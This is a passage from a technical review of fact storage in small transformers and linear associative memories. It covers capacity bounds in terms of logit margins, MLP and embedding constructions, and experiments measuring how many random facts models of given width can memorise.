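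Barnfield and colleagues prove that the facts fit below the limit by building a matrix that stores them. They reserve a small share of the $d$ coordinates, store all the facts in the rest with the plain sum, and compute each fact's strongest-competitor margin. Most margins are well above zero. For each fact whose margin falls below a chosen tolerance, they add an extra product of value and key in the reserved coordinates, weighted to raise the margin to twice the tolerance. So few facts need this repair that the additions cause little cross-talk.

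When the number of facts exceeds the limit, no $W$ can make every margin positive. The proof relies on each margin being a weighted sum of the entries of $W$. With too many facts, one can find positive multipliers for a large set of margins such that the multiplied margins add up to zero for every $W$, so the margins in that set can't all be positive.

The plain sum has a much lower limit than the best matrix, 1/8 instead of 1/2. Its cross-talk also affects the correct answer's own logit, which is 1 only on average. A typical fact is still recalled correctly up to the limit of 1/2, but among many facts a few will have both a low correct logit and an unusually strong competitor. In a 64-dimensional memory with 109 facts, the most that the plain sum can hold by this formula, the correct logits average about 6.1 standard deviations above the competitors' mean. The strongest competitor is usually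 only about 3.1 above it, but the extra margin is needed so that the few facts with unlucky logits are recalled correctly too.

Giorlandino and colleagues find that the best matrices avoid this waste by putting all the correct logits at nearly the same level, just above the likely level of the strongest competitor. When they trained matrices with 150 dimensions, the correct logits clustered in this way below capacity and spread out as the number of facts passed it. Small margins across the whole fact set may therefore be a sign of efficient storage in a linear memory that is nearly full. A few negative margins among many large ones would be closer to the behaviour of the plain sum.

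### What the limit means for 64 dimensions

A matrix with $d = 64$ has 4,096 weights. Solving the formulas for the number of facts gives:

| Memory and success criterion | Condition | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, every correct answer ranks first | $8F \log F = d^2$ | about 109 |
| Best matrix, every correct answer ranks first | $2F \log F = d^2$ | about 350 |
| The same, with a conjectured correction for small sizes | $F(2 \log F - 3 \log \log F) = d^2$ | about 570 |
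| Best matrix, correct answer beats the average of the top 15% of competitors | $F = 0.294\,d^2$ | about 1,200 |

The limit of 350 facts works out to nearly 12 weights per fact. Picking one answer out of $F$ takes $\log_2 F$ bits, so the limit is also about 0.72 bits per weight.

At this size, 350 is probably too low. The theorem concerns the limit of very large $F$ and $d$, which is approached slowly because the corrections shrink only with the logarithm of $F$. Giorlandino and colleagues' trained matrices stored more facts than the threshold predicts at every size they tried. Barnfield and colleagues propose the correction in the third row, which they derived from a simplified model and have not proved for the real one. Its predicted slope of −3 is close to the −2.97 they fitted to simulations at seven values of $d$. If the conjecture holds, the proven formula underestimates the capacity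 of a 64-dimensional memory by nearly 40%.

The threshold also applies to trained weights, which is rare in this literature. With fixed embeddings, the cross-entropy loss of a linear memory is convex, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a false minimum. Barnfield and colleagues point out that if any matrix stores the whole fact set, the matrix that minimises the loss will also do so, once the penalty on large weights is weak enough. The more serious restrictions are that the memory is linear, the embeddings are random and no two keys share a value, none of which holds for a transformer with an MLP and trainable embeddings.

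Matrices inside attention heads often have limited rank, because the head passes its input through a smaller number of dimensions. Giorlandino and colleagues calculate that the limit on $F \log F/d^2$ falls from 0.50 at full rank to only 0.46 at half rank, and to 0.31 at a quarter. In 64 dimensions, that is roughly 350 facts at full rank, 325 at half and 230 at a quarter. They prove that matrices of limited rank can reach these capacities, but the proof that such matrices can't exceed them covers only the version with private wrong answers.

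### When coming close is enough

The logarithm comes from requiring the correct answer to rank first for every fact. Adding facts adds competing answers, so the highest competing logit keeps rising. If the number of facts is a fixed multiple of $d^2$, no linear memory can rank every correct answer first once $d$ is large enough, but the correct answers may still be near the top.

Barnfield and colleagues propose a criterion for this case, the tail-average margin, which is the correct logit minus the average of the $k$ highest wrong logits. Suppose the correct answer has a logit of 3.95 and the wrong ones have logits of 4, 3.9, 3.8 and 0. The strongest-competitor margin is −0.05, so the model is wrong. With $k = 3$, the three highest wrong logits average 3.9, so the tail-average margin is +0.05. A positive tail-average margin guarantees that the correct answer is among the top $k$ candidates,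 because its logit must be higher than at least one of the $k$ highest wrong logits.

If $k$ is a fixed share of the competitors, the average logit of the top $k$ stays a fixed number of standard deviations above the mean however many facts there are. The logarithm therefore disappears, and the capacity is a constant times $d^2$. For the top 15%, the constant is about 0.294, which gives the 1,200 facts in the table. At that load, the theory predicts that nearly every correct answer will have a higher logit than about 94% of its competitors, but around 70 wrong answers will still have higher logits than the correct one.

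That would be useless for a model that has to output a single token, though it may be enough in an early layer whose output later layers refine. The result is also weaker than the threshold for ranking first, because it covers all but a vanishing fraction of the facts rather than every fact. It assumes a linear memory with random embeddings and weights that minimise a loss designed for this criterion. Ordinary cross-entropy penalises the strongest competitors much more heavily, so a transformer trained on it may not behave the same way.

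### The margin in an MLP

The nonlinear step in an MLP changes how keys overlap. Let $\phi(x)$ be the vector of $m$ hidden numbers that the MLP computes from an input $x$, and $B$ the matrix that turns them into the output, so that $\text{MLP}(x) = B\phi(x)$. Garcia and colleagues prove that one can rewrite any such MLP as an associative memory:

$$\text{MLP}(z) = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{t=1}^{F} y_t\, K(x_t, z), \qquad K(x, z) = \phi(x)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} \phi(z)$$

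The $x_t$ are stored inputs, $y_t$ is the MLP's output for $x_t$, and $\hat\Sigma$ is the average of $\phi(x_t)\phi(x_t)^\top$. The kernel function $K$ replaces the dot product between keys. Substituting $B\phi(x_t)$ for $y_t$ checks the formula, because the sum then contains $\hat\Sigma$ multiplied by its inverse, which leaves $B\phi(z)$.

This theorem holds for any weights as long as $\hat\Sigma$ has an inverse, so it covers trained MLPs, but we can learn little from it about how training stored the facts. The $y_t$ are whatever the MLP outputs, right or wrong, and the theorem would also hold if the real facts were replaced by any sufficiently varied set of at least $m$ inputs.

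To get a margin bound, Garcia and colleagues choose the weights themselves. Their MLP multiplies the input by two random matrices, multiplies the two results entry by entry, and applies a final matrix, which is the sum of the outer products of each fact's value and hidden vectors. The resulting kernel is approximately the squared dot product. Squaring leaves an overlap of 1 unchanged but shrinks smaller ones. In the two-fact example, the overlap of 0.6 would become 0.36, and the margin would rise from 0.4 to 0.64.

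When the embeddings are random and spread evenly in all directions, the minimum margin over the fact set satisfies, with high probability,

$$\gamma_{\min} \;\ge\; 1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F \log F}{md}}$$

The 1 is the signal and the rest is the worst cross-talk. $F$ is the number of facts, $m$ the number of hidden units, $d$ the length of the embedding vectors, and $C$ a constant that does not depend on any of them. Each of the MLP's three matrices has $md$ entries, so $md$ stands in for the number of parameters. The logarithm again comes from allowing for the worst fact and competitor.

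If $C = 1$, a value chosen only for illustration, an MLP with 64 dimensions and 256 hidden units would have a guaranteed margin of 0.56 with 500 facts, 0.35 with 1,000 and 0.04 with 2,000. If $C$ were 2, the bound would be negative at 1,000 facts. A negative bound means that the theorem no longer guarantees the facts, though the MLP may still store them. To keep the same guarantee when the number of facts doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, $md$ has to grow by a factor of 2.2.

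Requiring the bound to be positive gives a capacity at which the number of parameters grows as $F \log F$. No method could do better than a constant factor. There are $F^F$ ways to assign one of $F$ values to each of $F$ keys, so distinguishing them all takes $F \log_2 F$ bits. (The match is for parameters of unlimited precision. With a limited number of bits each, the construction needs an extra logarithmic factor in total.)

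The measured margins of these constructed MLPs followed the predicted curve closely, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.97. But even Garcia and colleagues' best construction, which fits its matrices to the data, needed 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a trained MLP to store the same facts. The formula is therefore useful for predicting how margins might scale in a trained model, but much less useful for predicting how large they should be.

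### Embeddings that cluster

Real embeddings are not spread evenly. Countries have similar vectors, and so do cities. For arbitrary embeddings, Garcia and colleagues' bound becomes

$$\gamma_{\min} \;\ge\; C\,S_{\text{sig}} - \sqrt{\frac{F \log F}{md}}\;P_{\text{key}}\,P_{\text{val}}\,P_{\text{align}}$$

The key penalty $P_{\text{key}}$ measures how strongly a query activates facts other than its own. The value penalty $P_{\text{val}}$ measures how much the stored values overlap with the difference between the correct answer and a competitor. $P_{\text{align}}$ is high when the facts a query activates by mistake are also those that interfere most with telling the two answers apart. The signal strength $S_{\text{sig}}$ falls when a competitor's value is close to the correct one.

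The two-fact memory shows why similar values are a problem. If the second value were (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1), the signal would drop from 1 to 0.4, the cross-talk would shrink from −0.6 to −0.24, and the margin would be 0.16. The number of parameters needed to store a given fact set grows with the square of the product of the penalties divided by $S_{\text{sig}}$, so doubling one penalty quadruples the number needed.

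An earlier measure of the same difficulty depends only on the values. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, define the decodability of a set of value vectors as

$$\rho = \max_{u_1, u_2, \dots}\; \min_{i \neq j}\; \frac{(v_i - v_j)\cdot u_i}{\lVert u_i \rVert\,\lVert v_i - v_j \rVert}$$

Here $u_i$ is the output that the MLP should produce for value $i$. The numerator is a margin, and dividing by the two lengths makes the result independent of scale. Decodability is the largest minimum normalised margin that any set of outputs could achieve. The best output can differ from the value itself. For example, if one value is (1, 0) and another is (2, 0), an output of (1, 0) gives the second a higher logit, while an output of (−1, 0) gives the first a higher logit. In Dugan and colleagues' experiments, $\rho$ predicted the required MLP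 size with an $R^2$ above 97%, for both trained and constructed MLPs. It is therefore one of the few margin-based quantities with direct support in trained weights, though the experiments used artificial embeddings.

If embeddings cluster only because they are stretched in some directions and squeezed in others, a linear transformation can even them out, and the memory can absorb that transformation into its weights. Dugan and colleagues used this to make their constructed MLPs up to 32 times smaller. Giorlandino and colleagues note that, for the same reason, stretching random Gaussian embeddings does not change the threshold of 1/2. Whether clustering reduces capacity therefore depends on whether the weights compensate for it. Trained weights might do so, but a plain sum does not. But compensation may not make the facts more robust to noisy queries. The matrix $W'$ removed the cross-talk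 between two overlapping keys, and an error of 0.5 still produced a tie.

### From possible weights to learned ones

Most of these results show that good weights exist. In *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026) ask whether gradient descent finds them from a limited number of examples. Much of the earlier work on training dynamics assumed embeddings at right angles, which makes the gradients easier to calculate but rules out the overlap that gives a memory its capacity.

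In their task, a one-layer transformer receives a sequence of $L$ random tokens. A special vector marks one of them, and the model must output that token's assigned partner. It has to learn where to look as well as which token goes with which. Their theorem compares a signal with several sources of noise, but the signal here is how well the attention weights line up with the marker, not part of a fact's margin. If noise from the MLP's random first layer is the largest obstacle, the number of training examples $n$ must satisfy, up to logarithmic factors,

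$$n \gtrsim \frac{F L^2}{d \sqrt{m}}$$

where $F$ is the number of token pairs to learn. Doubling the length of the sequence then quadruples the number of examples required, while wider embeddings or a wider MLP reduce it. For short sequences, the model can reach the best possible capacity with about as many examples as it takes to see every token once. With long sequences it needs either more parameters or more data.

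In a small transformer that fails to memorise a fact set, low margins may therefore come from too little training data rather than too few weights. The theorem covers only three gradient steps, with random embeddings and a frozen first MLP layer, and it guarantees accuracy close to 100% rather than a positive margin on every fact. But Vural and colleagues observed similar scaling in models trained to a low loss, which suggests that the trade-off isn't caused only by the three-step method. The two-token prompts in the 45-fact example are short enough to largely avoid this trade-off.

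### Facts in the embeddings

The results so far all treat the embeddings as given. Nichani and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that the whole network uses the embeddings, so they can't be adjusted to suit one memory inside it. But in a small transformer trained only on facts, training can adjust the embeddings to suit the memory.

Ravfogel and colleagues found that their trained models kept the answers in the subject embeddings, and they develop a rival theory to explain how. For $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, they prove that a one-layer transformer can store all $NR$ facts with an embedding dimension of $6R \log N + 1$ and a small MLP. Each subject's embedding consists of $R$ blocks, one per relation, and each block encodes the subject's answer under that relation. The relation token switches off every block except the one for its relation, and the MLP passes that block on.

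Going from a thousand subjects to a million would only double the required dimension, because the logarithm doubles. But the embedding table has a row for every subject, so it would have a thousand times as many rows, each about twice as long. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the total parameter count is similar to that in the associative-memory account. The facts are stored in a table from which the model reads one row per token, rather than in weights that take part in every calculation.

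They also prove a lower bound for chained questions, such as who the mother of someone's wife is, when the model must answer in one pass. With 1,000 subjects and 10 relations, the attention and MLP weights must hold at least about 77,000 bits, minus whatever the embeddings hold. If each embedding holds 64 bits, the requirement falls to about 12,000 bits. At 128 bits per embedding, the bound no longer requires the attention and MLP weights to hold anything.

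The best evidence that training can find such a solution is an experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues. They froze a trained MLP and gave the subjects new embeddings suited to an entirely new set of facts. The model then answered correctly on the new facts, which would have been impossible if the MLP had stored the old facts as key-value pairs. The theorem alone would be weaker evidence, since it relies on hand-built weights, an MLP with more layers than usual and no normalisation.

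In the associative-memory account, every new fact adds to the cross-talk of every old one. In the geometric account, a new subject adds a row to the table and possibly another competing answer, but it adds nothing to the vectors of existing subjects. Interference would come mainly from a subject's own answers under other relations, when the blocks overlap or the MLP fails to switch them off completely. Margins should then depend more on the number of relations per subject than on the total number of facts. A researcher could test this by comparing fact sets of equal size, some with many subjects and few relations, others with few subjects and many relations.

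Real transformers may well use both. Many names take several tokens, so no single row of the table could hold all the answers for a person. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that early layers might assemble a vector of those answers and later layers select from it. The early layers would then need some way to store what belongs in that vector.

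## Experiments that train small transformers on random facts

Most researchers who train small transformers on random facts ask how many facts a network of a given size can hold, and they check only the sign of the margin. A few have also measured the size of the margin and tested whether it matters when the query contains errors.

### Searching for the limit

Measuring a model's storage capacity takes more than one training run, because a model that memorises 500 facts might also be able to memorise 5,000. Researchers double the number of facts until training fails, then repeatedly test the midpoint between the largest number that succeeded and the smallest that failed. If a model memorises 800 facts but fails at 1,600, they next try 1,200. Near the limit, success can depend on the random starting weights, so each number of facts needs several runs.

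Basareh and colleagues mostly fixed the facts and searched for the narrowest one-layer model that could memorise them, starting at a width of 32 and halving it until training failed. They did this for eleven fact sets with three relations each. The last two columns of the table below follow from their formula for the number of weights.

| Facts | Smallest width (mean of three runs) | Share of weights in the embedding table | Weights per fact |
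|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3.3 | 25% | 5.4 |
| 780 | 9.0 | 68% | 4.5 |
| 6,240 | 14.3 | 92% | 5.2 |
| 49,920 | 19.0 | 99% | 6.4 |

The largest set has about 1,100 times as many facts as the smallest but needs less than six times the width. The best-fitting curve was

$$d_{\min} = 2.756 \,\log(N + 80.6) - 10.09$$

where $N$ is the number of facts. For large fact sets, doubling $N$ adds only about 1.9 to the required width.

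A power law was the main alternative. Basareh and colleagues compared the two curves by testing whether each missed the average results by more than the spread between runs would explain. The test rejected the power law, but only because of the largest fact sets. With the data up to 6,240 facts, both curves were acceptable. At 49,920 facts, the fitted power law predicts a width of about 23, but the measured width was 19.

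Basareh and colleagues correctly describe this as capacity growing exponentially with width, but the total number of weights still grows with the number of facts. With three relations, every three new facts bring a new entity, and each entity has its own row in the embedding table. The total number of weights per fact rises slowly in the larger sets, from 4.5 to 6.4. Storage theory predicts roughly this rise, because choosing one answer from a longer list takes more information.

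In the geometric account of Ravfogel and colleagues, a subject's embedding holds one block of numbers for each relation, so the required width should depend heavily on the number of relations. Another experiment by Basareh and colleagues bears on this prediction. They kept the total at 9,216 facts and varied the numbers of entities and relations, from 9,216 entities with one relation to 96 entities with 96 relations. The required width rose from 6 with one relation to 46 with 64 relations, and was 45 with 96.

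The direction of the increase fits the geometric account, but 46 numbers can't contain 64 separate blocks. Trained models must either pack the answers more tightly than the theorem's construction does or keep some of them outside the embeddings. The associative-memory account could also explain the increase, because with fewer entities the embedding table has fewer rows, so a model of the same width has fewer weights overall. The total fell from about 56,000 weights with one relation to 34,000 with 96.

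At a width of 8, one layer could hold about 730 facts, two layers 1,580, four layers 2,560 and sixteen layers 4,850. The sixteen-layer model therefore held less than seven times as many facts as the one-layer model. These figures may underestimate the capacity of the deeper models, because every model was limited to 40,000 training steps. The median one-layer run needed about half of those steps, while the deeper models needed 77% to 91%. Results also varied between runs, with the three two-layer runs ranging from 990 to 2,010 facts.

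### Capacity depends on training

This kind of search finds the largest fact set that a particular training method can fit into a model, which may be smaller than the largest set the model could represent. To see how much this matters, Basareh and colleagues repeated the width experiment but tuned only the learning rate and batch size. The required width then grew roughly as the 0.75 power of the number of facts. At that rate, the weights outside the embedding table grow faster than the number of facts, the opposite of what the full search found. The advantage of symmetric and composed facts over random ones also disappeared.

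The estimated minimum width also depends on how the optimiser samples the facts. It was larger when each step used a random sample, and an unlucky draw could cause a sudden rise in the loss that took many steps to undo. Using every fact in every step removed these spikes. Training also slows sharply as the width approaches the minimum, so a study that stops training early will overestimate the width required.

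A negative margin after training is therefore weak evidence that a model is too small. The width a model needs also depends on its architecture. A model based on OLMo-3, a newer design than GPT-2, needed a width of only 6 to memorise 6,240 facts, while the GPT-2 version needed about 14.

### Counting what an overloaded model recalls

Repeated searches for the largest fact set whose minimum margin is positive take a lot of compute. *Capacity Matters* (Changalidis and Härmä, 2025) used a method that takes less compute, called maximum attainable capacity. Each model was trained once on a large fact set, and its capacity was the number of facts it got right. This is the number of facts with positive margins in a set where other facts have negative margins.

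Their facts were not random. They came from SNOMED, a large database of medical concepts and the relations between them, and each fact paired a concept and a relation with a second concept. For one-layer models with widths from 16 to 128, the average results were:

| Facts in training | Facts recalled | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 999 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 9,874 | 98.7% |
| 50,000 | 46,939 | 93.9% |
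| 100,000 | 88,240 | 88.2% |

These counts are hard to interpret as limits on storage. The same kind of model recalled 88,240 facts from the largest set but failed to recall about 3,000 from the set of 50,000, when it clearly had room for more. If the models had run out of space, wider ones should also have done much better, but with 100,000 facts, models of width 16 recalled 88,236 and models of width 128 recalled 88,248.

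The failures must have another cause. Changalidis and Härmä had kept only one answer for each pair of concept and relation, which rules out identical keys with different answers. They suggest that the optimiser may have got stuck. This is plausible because they used a single learning rate throughout, and tuning mattered a lot for Basareh and colleagues. The count is best read as a lower bound on what the model could store.

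Changalidis and Härmä also found that extra layers brought no benefit and sometimes reduced recall. They divided a fixed total width between the layers, so each layer in a two-layer model was half as wide. Their result is therefore compatible with the increase measured by Basareh and colleagues, who kept the width of each layer the same.

### Which components matter

Other researchers used the search to find out which components of a one-layer transformer contribute most to storage. Each of their facts consists of two input tokens and a random label, with the labels divided as evenly as possible among the facts. They built a network in which each component could be turned on or off, and searched for the largest fact set that each combination could learn with 100% accuracy. They tried eleven sets of starting weights at every size, and counted the fact set as learned if any of them reached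 that accuracy.

| Change to the network | Effect on the number of facts |
|---|---|
| Adding an MLP | +60% to +373% |
| Adding normalisation, without an MLP | +79% to +174% |
| Adding normalisation, with an MLP | +2% to +42% |
| Adding a residual connection around the MLP | −1% to +34% |
| Adding biases to the MLP | −5% to +22% |
| Using GELU instead of ReLU | 0% to +13% |

(ReLU is a nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and GELU is a smoother version of it. Each range covers the possible settings of the other components.)

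The MLP made by far the largest difference. It helped most when the network had no normalisation and no learned attention, because the MLP then supplied the only nonlinear step. The 60% at the bottom of the range may be too low, because those networks memorised all 1,024 available facts once they had an MLP and might have learned more from a larger set.

Networks without an MLP could still store facts, and those with neither an MLP nor normalisation held about 208. This agrees with the proof by Nichani and colleagues that attention and embeddings can store facts on their own, but they seem to store far fewer in a network this small.

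The table leaves out one combination that the researchers couldn't explain. Networks with a ReLU MLP and normalisation, but no biases and no residual connection around the MLP, did almost as badly as networks with no MLP. Changing any one of several minor settings restored normal performance. Testing only this combination would have made the MLP seem nearly useless.

Replacing learned attention with a fixed rule that gave both tokens equal weight allowed most networks to store more facts, by up to 39%. Learned attention can also produce equal weights, so its capacity can't be lower in principle. The optimiser must have found worse solutions when it also had to train the attention weights. Removing attention and summing a separate embedding for each position worked better still. For two-token facts, attention apparently does little more than bring the two tokens' information to the same place.

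When the vocabulary, the hidden layer and the width all grew together, the number of facts grew roughly with the square of the width, whereas Basareh and colleagues found exponential growth. In both experiments, the number of facts was close to proportional to the total number of weights, apart from a logarithmic factor. The total number of weights also grew with the square of the width when all three grew together, but in Basareh and colleagues' experiment it grew mainly through new rows in the embedding table.

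### Weights written by hand

The same researchers then tried to construct the weights of such a network without gradient descent. If people understood how a trained network stores facts, they should be able to build one that stores about as many. The researchers used a simplified model in which two embeddings feed a layer of ReLU neurons, which feeds the logits.

Their method assigns a set of neurons to each label, and the sets overlap because there are more labels than neurons. It then chooses embedding weights of −1, 0 or 1 so that all of a label's neurons are inactive whenever the input is a fact with that label. Each neuron has negative weights into the logits of its own labels, so when it is active it lowers those logits and leaves the others unchanged.

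Suppose label A has neurons 1 and 2, label B has neurons 2 and 3, and label C has neurons 1 and 3. For a fact whose answer is A, neurons 1 and 2 are inactive. If neuron 3 has an activation of 2 and the output weights are −1, then A has a logit of 0, while B and C have logits of −2, so the strongest-competitor margin is 2. If neuron 3 were also inactive, all three labels would tie at 0.

The correct logit in this design is always exactly 0 and no other logit can be higher, so the margin is never negative and every failure is a tie. Adding facts makes ties more likely because each neuron has to be inactive for more inputs, which leaves fewer that can activate it.

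| Model | Facts stored, at 90% accuracy | Facts stored, at 100% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All weights written by hand | 9.7 times fewer than trained | Gap widens with size, reaching about 27 times fewer |
| Embeddings by hand, output weights trained | About 3.5 times fewer | About 3.5 times fewer |

At 90% accuracy, the hand-written model's capacity grew almost as fast with width as the trained model's, with fitted exponents of 1.93 and 1.97 respectively. At 100% accuracy, it fell further behind as the models grew, so a few difficult facts limited it much more than they limited the trained model. Training only the output weights kept the gap at a factor of about 3.5, so some of the loss comes from the hand-written output weights and the rest must come from the embeddings. In preliminary tests, an adapted version of the MLP construction by Dugan and colleagues stored more facts than either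 design, though still far fewer than the trained model.

The trained networks seemed to identify labels by patterns of active neurons, whereas the hand-written model uses inactive ones. The trained weights were also more spread out than the three values chosen by hand, especially when the network held as many facts as it could.

The researchers found another design for networks with one more hidden neuron than there are input tokens. The first token switches off every neuron except its own and a constant one. The second token sets the first token's neuron to a value that encodes the label, and the output weights give the highest logit to the label whose code is nearest to that value. This network can store a label for every possible pair of tokens. The labels with the next-highest logits depend only on the correct label's number, so when the correct label is 7, they are always 6 and 8. An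 error in the first token's neuron of more than half the gap between neighbouring codes would change the answer.

Networks with the same recall can use quite different mechanisms. Similar margins wouldn't show that two networks work the same way either, since rescaling the output weights can change the margins without changing any answer. Researchers have to examine or change the activations to find out whether a fact depends on active neurons, inactive ones or a single value.

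### A stored memory behind an attention layer

In the two-token task, each key reaches the MLP in nearly the same form every time. Garcia and colleagues also studied what happens when other text surrounds the key. Their inputs consist of filler tokens, the key, more filler and a final query token, after which the model must output the key's value. The attention layer has to find the key and pass it to the MLP.

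Garcia and colleagues trained the attention layer and the MLP separately. They first trained the attention layer on a practice version of the task in which each key's answer was the key itself, so it learned to deliver keys without learning any facts. They then froze it. They trained the MLP on 2,048 random facts, froze that too, and inserted it behind the attention layer. If the MLP answers correctly on its own but the combined network doesn't, the error must come from the query that attention delivers.

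They repeated this with MLPs of 16 sizes, from 16 to 256 hidden units, using four random starts for each. As MLP size increased, the minimum margin rose above zero, at which point the MLP on its own recalled every fact. But the combined network was less accurate than the MLP alone until the minimum margin was clearly above zero.

The lag comes from the filler that attention mixes into each query. Suppose the attention output is 0.9 times the key plus 0.1 times a filler vector, where the key and filler vector are at right angles and each has length 1. After rescaling to length 1, the query is about 0.11 away from the true key. Garcia and colleagues varied the filler from 2 to 16 tokens and found that longer filler produced larger errors.

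They also disturbed the keys directly, by adding an error of known length in a random direction. For an MLP with 256 facts, the minimum margin fell in proportion to the length of the error. This matches a bound they prove for random embeddings, which in simplified form is

$$\gamma_{\text{noisy}} \;\ge\; \gamma_{\min} - c\,\epsilon\,\sqrt{\frac{F \log F}{d}}$$

Here $\gamma_{\min}$ is the minimum margin with exact keys, $\epsilon$ is the largest error in a query, $F$ is the number of facts and $d$ is the width. The factor $c$ depends on how quickly the MLP's response changes as the query moves. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives the error that the memory is guaranteed to tolerate:

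$$\epsilon_{\text{safe}} = \frac{\gamma_{\min}}{c}\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{F \log F}}$$

Dividing by $c$ corrects for the scale of the weights but not for the number of facts. At the same width, margin and $c$, a memory with 2,048 facts tolerates errors a little less than half as large as a memory with 512 facts does. Comparing raw minimum margins between fact sets of different sizes would not account for this difference.

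The bound allows for the worst direction of error and the weakest fact, so queries beyond $\epsilon_{\text{safe}}$ may still get the right answer.

### Margins for each key

The minimum margin can be a poor guide to how many answers a network will get right. Suppose two MLPs each store 2,048 facts and have the same minimum margin of 0.01. In the first, one fact has that margin and all the others have margins above 0.5. In the second, half of the facts have margins near 0.01. If the query errors are large enough to overturn a margin of 0.1, the first network will make about one mistake and the second about a thousand.

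Garcia and colleagues therefore looked at the whole distribution of margins, with one margin per key. They used the same frozen attention layer and range of MLP sizes, and pooled the margins from the four random starts. They used each distribution to estimate the share of usable keys, meaning those with enough margin to withstand the errors that attention introduces. This share closely followed the accuracy of the combined network.

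This is some of the most direct evidence that margin size provides information that accuracy does not. Even when two MLPs both recall every fact in isolation, their margins can be used to predict which will do worse inside a transformer. However, the relevant threshold depends on the attention layer, and a network with longer filler would need a higher one. A researcher who wants to use the method for prediction should set the threshold from measured query errors before looking at the accuracy.

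For their capacity measurements, Garcia and colleagues instead trained the attention layer around a frozen MLP. This creates a new problem, because the attention layer can learn some of the facts itself. They checked for this by replacing the MLP with one that stored a new set of facts, without training the network further. A network that relied on the MLP for its facts should then answer from the new set.

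Networks tested only on their original facts appeared to store roughly two to eight times as many facts per MLP weight as networks required to succeed after the swap. To pass the stricter test, Garcia and colleagues had to remove the residual connection after attention and fix two of the attention matrices. An ordinary transformer keeps that connection and learns those matrices, so its final margin may combine facts from the MLP with facts stored elsewhere.

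### Books, authors and rephrased prompts

Garcia and colleagues also tried a task closer to ordinary language. They took 16,384 pairs of books and authors from Goodreads and wrote each fact in 16 wordings, such as "The author of 1984 is George Orwell". The one-layer model had to predict every token of the sentence. A frozen MLP held the facts, a small trainable component handled the wording, and a learned switch set how much the model used each.

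The complete model named the correct author 99.84% of the time, almost as often as the MLP alone. This result depended on the MLP's training objective, which was to reproduce each author's full embedding vector. An MLP of the same size trained on cross-entropy recalled every fact by itself, but the model containing it reached only about 90% accuracy.

Garcia and colleagues attribute the difference to this closer match, since cross-entropy only rewards an output that ranks the right author above the others. Margins too small to withstand the query errors would also explain the lower accuracy. Another possible explanation is that the MLP's output is mixed with that of the wording component, which could change an output that had the right ranking but the wrong direction or length. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but it shows that perfect recall in isolation doesn't guarantee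 recall in a sentence.

They then replaced the MLP with one that assigned new authors to 1,638 of the books, a tenth of the total. The model gave the new author 99.8% of the time, and 99.9% for wordings it had not seen in training. It also kept 99.9% of the unchanged facts. This is strong evidence that the model looked up authors in the MLP and that its attention delivered usable keys for different wordings.

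AlphaEdit, the best of the methods that adjusted the existing weights, got only 48% of the changed facts right and lost about 23% of the facts that were meant to stay the same. Interference between facts in shared weights would produce this kind of damage. Replacing the whole MLP avoids it, but requires a complete list of the facts the MLP should contain, which nobody has for an ordinary language model.

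### Natural text, unequal frequencies and related facts

Even the book test is far from natural text. Garcia and colleagues made every title and every author's name a single token, and chose one book per author. In an ordinary vocabulary, "And Then There Were None" is several tokens, which the model must combine into a key before it can look up the fact. A small margin in such a model could come from a poorly formed key as easily as from a weak memory.

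Real facts also differ greatly in how often they appear. Basareh and colleagues tested this with sets of up to 12,480 facts. The most common fact appeared $N$ times per training step, the second most common about $N/2$ times, and so on down to once for the rarest. The required width grew much as it did when all facts appeared equally often.

This result is reassuring about skewed data, but less so about rare facts, because even the rarest fact appeared in every step, up to 40,000 times in all. A language model may see an obscure fact only a few times. Minimum width also doesn't measure how secure each fact is. Common facts contribute more to the loss, so they might end up with much larger margins than rare ones even when the model gets all of them right. Plotting margin against frequency in these models would be a simple test of this.

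Random facts have no similar subjects or answers. When Garcia and colleagues made their random embeddings more alike by stretching them along a shared direction, every type of MLP they tested, including those trained by gradient descent, needed more weights to store the same number of facts. They also tested their construction using the inputs and outputs of a middle layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, as keys and values. The number of weights the construction needed still grew with the number of facts as predicted, but these pairs need not correspond to anything a person would call a fact.

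## Telling a stored fact from copying or a rule

A large margin does not show whether the model recalled a stored fact, copied the answer from the prompt or worked it out with a rule. Researchers compute the margin from the final logits alone, and all three processes can produce the same logits. If France has a logit of 9 and Peru 2, the strongest-competitor margin is 7 in all three cases.

To find out whether an answer comes from a stored fact, copying or a rule, researchers have to change something that affects one source but not the others. Copying fails when the answer is missing from the prompt. A model can't look up a random fact its training never included. A rule still works on keys the model has never seen.

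### A mean margin of 11.8 without a stored fact

*Retrieval Motif Emergence in Small Transformers*, an unreviewed study by an independent researcher, contains a clear example of a large margin that doesn't come from stored facts. The model has two layers, two attention heads in each and a width of 48. Each prompt lists three key-value pairs and then repeats one of the keys as a query. For example, after the pairs K3 V4, K1 V7 and K5 V0 and the query K5, the correct output is V0. Because the pairings change from prompt to prompt, the model can't store the answer in its weights and has to find it in the prompt.

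| Prompts | Accuracy | Mean margin |
|---|---|---|
| Training, three pairs | 99.8% | 12.8 |
| Test, three pairs | 95.6% | 11.8 |
| Test, four pairs | 72.8% | 4.8 |

The model has learned to search the prompt, which is its only source of information about K5. Seen alone, a margin of 11.8 could be mistaken for evidence that the model had memorised its facts very securely.

A model can have a high mean margin and still get many prompts wrong. On the four-pair prompts, which are longer than any in training, the mean margin was 4.8, but the model got 136 of 500 prompts wrong. On a single prompt, a margin of 4.8 would put the correct answer ahead of its competitor by odds of more than 100 to 1. If these are margins over the strongest competitor, the margin is zero or negative on each of the 136 prompts the model got wrong, so it must average at least 6.6 on the other 364.

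The study doesn't define its margin. If it measured the margin against one specified competitor, some wrong answers could also have positive margins, which would change the arithmetic. Either way, the mean margin was comfortably positive even though more than one in four answers were wrong.

### Trained and held-out keys

With a fact set, the simplest control is to leave some keys out of training and compare their margins with those of the trained keys. The tokens in the held-out keys should still appear in other trained keys. In the 45-fact example, one could leave out (Paris, capital_of) but keep Paris under other relations and capital_of with other subjects. If Paris never appeared in training, a low margin might only mean that its embedding was untrained.

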